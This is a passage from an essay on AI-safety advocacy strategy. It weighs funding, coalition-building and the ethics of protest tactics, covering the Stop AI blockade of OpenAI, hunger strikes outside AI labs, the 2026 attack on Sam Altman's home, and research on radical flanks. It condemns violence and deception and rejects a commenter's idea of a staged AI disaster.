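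Broad coalitions are therefore safer when the demand serves every member. An outside audit could check both a chatbot's effect on children and its ability to help with a cyberattack, so parents and people worried about extinction could both support it. A ban on more capable models would do little for a parent who objects to existing chatbots.

### Backlash and party politics

Warnings about AI can encourage the work they are meant to stop. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, and Transformer reports that it helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The researcher Richard Ngo has argued more generally that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because people then find their own responses, such as starting a rival company. The CeSIA essay partly agrees, calling "awareness without asks" the main mistake. On this view,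 a specific demand is useful even in a campaign to raise public concern, because it gives worried people something better to do.

Messengers can also cause a backlash. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words, but opponents could still use them against people who had never agreed with him.

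Party politics is another danger, because a law may need votes from both sides. Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI than other Americans but were less supportive of regulation, so making them more afraid might not win many of their votes. In the Engagious groups, conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation", but were more willing to accept specific measures. Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

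A specific demand may therefore appeal more to conservatives than a general call for caution. Liberals instead worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Campaigners could answer this by specifying who would carry out the audits and what would happen to a company that failed one.

These studies provide more evidence about how people react to a message than about what happens after a campaign loses. None measured whether a failed ban campaign makes legislators less willing to pass an audit law. The ranking above depends partly on a guess about that effect, so these studies can neither confirm nor refute the ranking.

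### Should funders judge campaigns or organisations?

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to spread grants across different organisations and methods, accept many failures, and judge all the grants together over as long a period as possible. Much of the money will seem wasted, because nobody knows beforehand which effort will matter. Some failed campaigns also contribute to later gains. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed, but courts later granted much of what its supporters had wanted.

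The invented numbers show why it can help to judge campaigns together. If the funder supports all three, and a failed ban campaign still halves the audit law's chance, the expected cut in risk is:

(0.015 × 20) + (0.985 × 0.18 + 0.015 × 0.36) × 0.5 ≈ 0.39

Without the ban campaign, the total would be 0.18 (0.36 × 0.5). That campaign ranked last when we compared them one by one, but here it adds 0.21 points, more than either of the others. Public concern has made a ban more likely, which helps only if someone is asking for one. The funder should probably support separate groups for each campaign, because an organisation known for demanding a ban may struggle to get into meetings where officials work out the details of an audit law.

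A funder who cares only about the average reduction in risk still has reasons to spread money across several approaches. The tenth advocate for an audit law probably adds less than the first, and a funder who tries several approaches learns more about which ones work. One reader of Pragmatic AI Safety correctly objected to the usual comparison with finance. Investors spread their money to avoid large swings in its value, and they accept a lower average return for this, but someone trying to prevent extinction should care only about the average reduction in risk.

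Teles and Schmitt recommend judging organisations instead of campaigns, based on how well a group notices changing circumstances, adapts its tactics and influences the people who matter. A good organisation may also help others in ways its own results don't show, for example by training young staff who leave for more prominent groups. Funders need people who know the field well enough to make these judgements, because advocates exaggerate their own importance, rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous.

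A group with a vague aim can fail for years without anyone noticing. If it promises to "raise awareness", it can point to any news story as progress. A funder with a varied portfolio can excuse every loss as one of the failures it expected. The evaluators Teles and Schmitt want to rely on may be friends of the people they are judging.

Funders can reduce this problem without giving up indirect work. Suppose a group wants to make AI more salient to voters. It could list 40 similar towns, choose 20 at random for its campaign, and survey all 40 before it starts and again a year later. The campaign might count as a success if the share of people who name AI, unprompted, among the country's three biggest problems rises by at least 3 percentage points more in the campaign towns than in the others. If the difference is less than 1 point, the campaign has failed and the funder stops paying for that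 method.

The survey would need to be large enough to detect a 3-point difference, and news about the campaign might spread to the other towns. A win would still not show that more salience leads to better laws. The funder could test that by checking whether the campaign towns' legislators became more likely to sponsor an audit bill.

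## Which tactics are ethically acceptable, and does disruption work?

A group that will lose its funding unless more voters name AI as a problem has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it can meet that condition whether or not it tells the truth. Any clear goal creates some temptation of this kind, because success conditions rarely include the harm a campaign does to other people.

High stakes make the temptation stronger. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so an activist might reason that even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth 8,000 lives on average:

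8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

This reasoning would seem to justify almost any crime. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can estimate so small a chance, and the harm to the victim is much less speculative. A crime might just as easily raise the risk by one in a million, for instance by discrediting everyone who campaigns for a safety law, and the same multiplication would then give an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

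Ruthenis understood why people who expect a catastrophe might want to stop being nice and do something drastic, but thought such plans would fail, hurt people and ruin the chances of more realistic projects. Ruthenis was less sure about milder departures from the usual standards, and worried that relaxing them at all could gradually lead to something much worse.

### From argument to violence

Honest argument raises few ethical objections because it leaves listeners free to disagree. But an advocate can still mislead people with true statements, for example by quoting only the most pessimistic experts.

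Appeals to self-interest are more awkward. Ruthenis suggested that advocates use better pay to attract AI researchers into safety work, but this could be manipulative because the advocates' real reason is to get the researchers away from dangerous work. Ruthenis proposed being open about that reason, so that researchers can decide knowing what the advocates want.

Public criticism can damage a person's reputation, which is fair if it is accurate and concerns what they did in their job, but not if it blames junior staff for decisions they didn't make. It becomes harassment when critics follow people home. A lawful rally raises few further objections. Demonstrators at one outside OpenAI in October 2026, part of a nationwide protest, called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

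Hunger strikers put only their own bodies at risk, but they try to make someone else feel responsible for what happens to them. An executive who gives in because a stranger might die has not changed their mind about AI, and may encourage others to starve themselves.

A blockade burdens people who never agreed to it, including employees and visitors with no say over the company's plans. A locked door can also be dangerous in a fire.

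Deception keeps people from deciding based on the facts. It would be especially damaging in this field because campaigners ask the public to trust forecasts that most people can't check. Threats are worse because they work through fear and the victims can't know whether anyone will carry them out. Violence can do irreversible harm, and the attacker alone decides that the victim deserves it.

### Three ways to test a plan

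Ruthenis proposed that activists imagine everyone learning of their plan and all the reasoning behind it, and drop the plan if this would make it fail and destroy their credibility. The test adapts a maxim of the mathematician Claude Shannon, who told designers of secret codes to assume that the enemy knows the system. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret.

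The publicity test rules out most deception, but a cruel plan might pass it if the public dislikes the victims. The test needn't forbid ordinary confidentiality, since a journalist can keep a source's name secret and still explain publicly why journalists do this.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everyone means well. Suppose several people could each take the same action alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them has made a serious mistake.

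Suppose 20 groups could each stage a stunt that would in fact harm the whole movement, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If each group first had to convince an independent reviewer who makes the same mistake 10 per cent of the time, it would go ahead wrongly only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one stunt would fall to:

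1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Real groups read the same news and often know one another, so their mistakes aren't independent, and a reviewer who shared their assumptions would catch fewer of those mistakes. Reviewers would also block some good plans. Bostrom and colleagues still recommend that people in this position lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. That is sensible advice for someone planning a stunt that would harm every other campaigner, but worse advice for a whistleblower, whose colleagues may have their own reasons to want silence.

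The philosopher John Rawls considered when people in a mostly just democracy may break the law in protest. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. The protesters accept their punishment, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified under three conditions:

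- The injustice is serious and clear, as when a state denies a minority the right to vote.
- The protesters have made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
- If several groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they hold back or coordinate so that their combined protests don't undermine respect for the law.

### A blockade and a staged disaster

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The group demands a permanent international ban on developing AI.

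The blockade easily passes the publicity test, because the protesters wanted everyone to know what they were doing and why. It is more open to the unilateralist's curse, since a few people could act without asking the many other groups whose reputations might suffer, although the damage was limited because police could cut the chain.

The blockade clearly met only some of Rawls's conditions. It was public and non-violent, and the protesters stayed to face the police. But normal politics had not clearly failed, since California passed SB 53 seven months later. Stop AI could answer that no legislature had come close to a ban, though few campaigners had yet asked a legislature for one.

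It is also hard to say whether the injustice was clear. Rawls thought civil disobedience suited plain violations of basic rights better than disputes over economic policy, where people disagree about complicated facts. Risking everyone's lives without their consent would be a grave injustice, but people disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Rawls's theory therefore offers little help to protesters who want to convince the public of a forecast.

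One commenter on lc's post suggested a much more severe tactic, deliberately using an AI system to cause enough harm to frighten governments into acting, but short of a catastrophe. Another had been thinking about the same idea for about two years, but saw a risk that it would backfire.

This plan fails every test. It depends on people believing that the disaster was a real accident, so publicity would destroy both the plan and the credibility of every genuine warning. One overconfident person could carry it out, and nobody could reverse it. Rawls's theory could not excuse it either, because it would be secret and would hurt people. Yet it has a clear success condition, such as a new law within a year, so having one is little evidence that a campaign is acceptable.

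### Punishment and publicity

In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the blockaders, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officers had told the protesters they could continue on a public pavement a few feet away. The district attorney said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for the sake of a cause.

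Kaufmyn defended the blockade on grounds of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and immediate harm when no reasonable legal alternative exists. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her, but the jury was not persuaded. A jury could accept that AI is dangerous and still reject the defence, since a few hours' delay at one office would not have made anyone safer.

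The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced Kaufmyn to two weeks in jail, of which she expected to serve seven days, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices. She reported to jail in August. Police have arrested several Stop AI members at protests since 2024, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

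Jail seems to have brought the group more attention than its own publicity did. About 20 members came to a press conference before the trial, but only one news outlet attended, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The Guardian covered Kaufmyn's jailing, and NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* repeated the story for readers in India. A supporter compared her to Rosa Parks. Unlike Parks, who broke the bus segregation rule she was protesting against, Kaufmyn broke a trespassing law she did not object to, so fewer people could see the injustice in the arrest itself.

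Stop AI also targeted OpenAI, which could have stopped its own work but had no power to grant the group's demand for an international ban. Kaufmyn has since turned to San Francisco's elected supervisors, because she thinks legislators have to stop the companies. The supervisors can't ban AI development worldwide either, but they could pass a resolution calling for a ban.

### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who is also associated with Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

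Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike that month outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They wanted the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons. Sheremet continued for longer but also ended his strike without getting the statement.

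Both strikes had a named target and a specific demand, but no deadline except how long the strikers could go without food. The London demand was better designed because Google would have had to stop only if its rivals did too, so Hassabis could not object that less careful companies would overtake his own. A year later, some company leaders signaled that they might slow down if their rivals did. Hacking by AI agents that summer and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic explain this better than the hunger strikes do, although the strikers may have made the idea more familiar.

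It is also reasonable for a company to refuse to meet hunger strikers, because meeting them might encourage more people to stop eating. Campaigners who want a reply should therefore first ask in a way that a company can answer without encouraging hunger strikes, such as a letter from shareholders or members of parliament.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who, prosecutors say, was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

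He faces federal and state charges, including two state counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

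Police also detained two people over a separate shooting at Altman's home, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*, which said it was unclear whether the incidents were connected. A few months earlier, a member of Stop AI had disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn appealed to him to get in touch.

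PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

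Altman wrote that much criticism of the industry came from "sincere concern" and that he welcomed debate, but he thought "incendiary" language might be adding to the danger. He asked everyone to calm their rhetoric and tactics, according to The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*. Campaigners who believe that AI might kill everyone will have to use some frightening language, but they can tell frightened people what they can lawfully do and avoid presenting individuals as the obstacle.

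Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants a treaty that would halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence and put the most powerful chips in internationally supervised data centres. He accepts that states would have to enforce the treaty by force, including, if diplomacy failed, a conventional airstrike on a data centre operating in breach of it. He argues that this differs from a lone attacker's violence, which nobody can predict or avoid, because a state can announce a law in advance and people can avoid punishment by obeying it.

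Yudkowsky's main argument against unlawful violence is that it could not prevent extinction. If one executive, researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue the work. He contrasts this with climate change, where stopping even one coal power station means a little less carbon in the air. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. He also thinks violence makes a movement lose the sympathy it needs to win a treaty. He notes that some supporters of faster AI development have been taunting their opponents to turn violent, which he thinks they would not do if they expected violence to hurt their own side.

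This argument also applies to some lawful campaigns. If nothing changes when one developer stops, persuading that developer to stop achieves little, unless its example helps bring about a law. Yudkowsky would probably accept this, since he thinks only a worldwide ban would be enough. People who expect less from a treaty, or who think a year's delay is valuable, can disagree with him about replacement and still reject violence, because the moral objection to attacking people doesn't depend on whether the attack would work.

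He adds that statistics favour non-violent movements. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the best-known source, found that 53 per cent of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Most of these campaigns tried to bring down a government or end an occupation, so they are only loosely comparable to a campaign for an AI law. Movements may also turn to violence where success is already unlikely, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

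Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that violent revolutions have succeeded, and that winners tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards. Another pointed out that he had limited his claim mainly to states with functioning police, which excludes most of those examples. A reader who had reviewed studies of protest was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't, but thought it unclear whether violent protests backfire and put the chance at 40 per cent.

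If an attack scared other executives into leaving the industry, their companies could replace them. Those who stayed would have good reason to tighten security and keep outsiders away, which would make it harder for independent evaluators to work inside the companies.

### Does disruption help moderate groups?

After the attack on Altman's home, KRDO quoted a source who said it was "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank", the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics or aims. A radical flank could help moderate groups by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous.

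In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants in an experiment read the same description of the moderate group, but what they read about a second group varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less radical in comparison, which made participants identify with it more.

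The disruptive group itself usually becomes less popular. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma*, on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly. These results are compatible with the later ones, because people can dislike a group that blocks roads and still come to like another group that doesn't.

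Researchers in Britain found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protests, so something else that month may have contributed.

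Polls that ask people directly about disruption are much less encouraging. Shawn Patterson and Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans in 2022 about disruptive, non-violent climate protests. Of those who answered, 46 per cent said such protests made them less supportive of action on climate change, 13 per cent said more supportive, and 40 per cent said they made no difference. But people are poor judges of what changes their minds, and someone annoyed by a traffic jam may say they support climate action less without changing how they vote.

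Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used election results to study the effects of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. He found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, enough to decide that year's election. Riots in many cities are very different from one man's attack on a house, but these results suggest that a moderate group's gain in an online experiment may not carry over to an election in which voters are frightened.

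A moderate AI group can benefit from the contrast only if people can tell it apart from the radical one. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. PauseAI and Stop AI are both young and have similar names. After the attack on Altman's home, both faced questions about a man who belonged to neither. A voter who confuses them will probably blame both for a blockade. The groups also need the public to notice the protest, which Stop AI has rarely achieved.

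Moderate groups should not count on benefiting from illegal protest, and they would fail the publicity test if they secretly encouraged it. They can make their own rules of conduct well known in advance, so that reporters can check them after an attack.

### Does confronting researchers drive them away?

Studies of public opinion provide little evidence about AI researchers, whom lc wanted to persuade to stop. A voter who dislikes a protest can still support a different group, but a commenter on lc's post warned that a researcher who feels accused may stop listening to everyone who worries about AI. The commenter thought advocates should treat researchers as future allies and win them over with good arguments.

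One commenter compared AI safety with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its supporters argued passionately, people took them for cranks, and they made matters worse by blaming the public's stupidity. Another commenter thought that governments turn to trusted experts in a crisis, and that people known for causing trouble might lose this influence when they most needed it. A third cited a political scientist's model of sanctions on Iran, which predicted that outside pressure would destroy domestic opposition to nuclear weapons. This prediction directly challenges lc's analogy with Israel's policy.

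Several readers replied that fear of giving offence also did harm. Some felt a vague social pressure not to discuss slowing AI, although others said they had debated it for years without trouble. One reader had long opposed calls for a ban because it seemed wiser to first win over the AI industry, which employed most of the acknowledged experts. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree, and this reader thought limiting them would be far harder if the only experts had worked for oil companies.

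This reader changed position for two reasons. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030, which left less time for quiet persuasion. They had also stopped counting on a ban becoming easier once the danger was more obvious. They still thought that a well-coordinated group should do the outreach after consulting others, because of the unilateralist's curse.

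Another commenter suggested that anger at DeepMind could be a hopeful sign, because people get really angry at a strange idea only when they think it might be true. But anger is an unreliable sign, since people also get angry at unfair accusations. Advocates who count both agreement and anger as progress can't tell when a campaign is failing.

Events since 2022 give both sides some support. More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 letter after years of public criticism and several protests outside their offices, so critics had clearly not driven all of them away. But the signatories may have worried because of what they saw at work rather than the criticism, and nobody has compared researchers whom activists confronted with similar researchers they approached politely. Coxon's accusation was as blunt as anything Stop AI had said, and some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with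 him. They knew him and could not dismiss him as ignorant of the work, as they might dismiss an outside protester.

The risk of causing offence also depends on what a campaign demands. A campaign that needs a researcher's voluntary help, such as resigning or sharing concerns with an evaluator, should avoid insulting that researcher. A campaign for a law can accept more hostility from company leaders, because they will have to obey the law whether or not they like its supporters. Even then, campaigners should criticise only decisions and the people who made them, because employees they offend may later be the only people who can report a danger.
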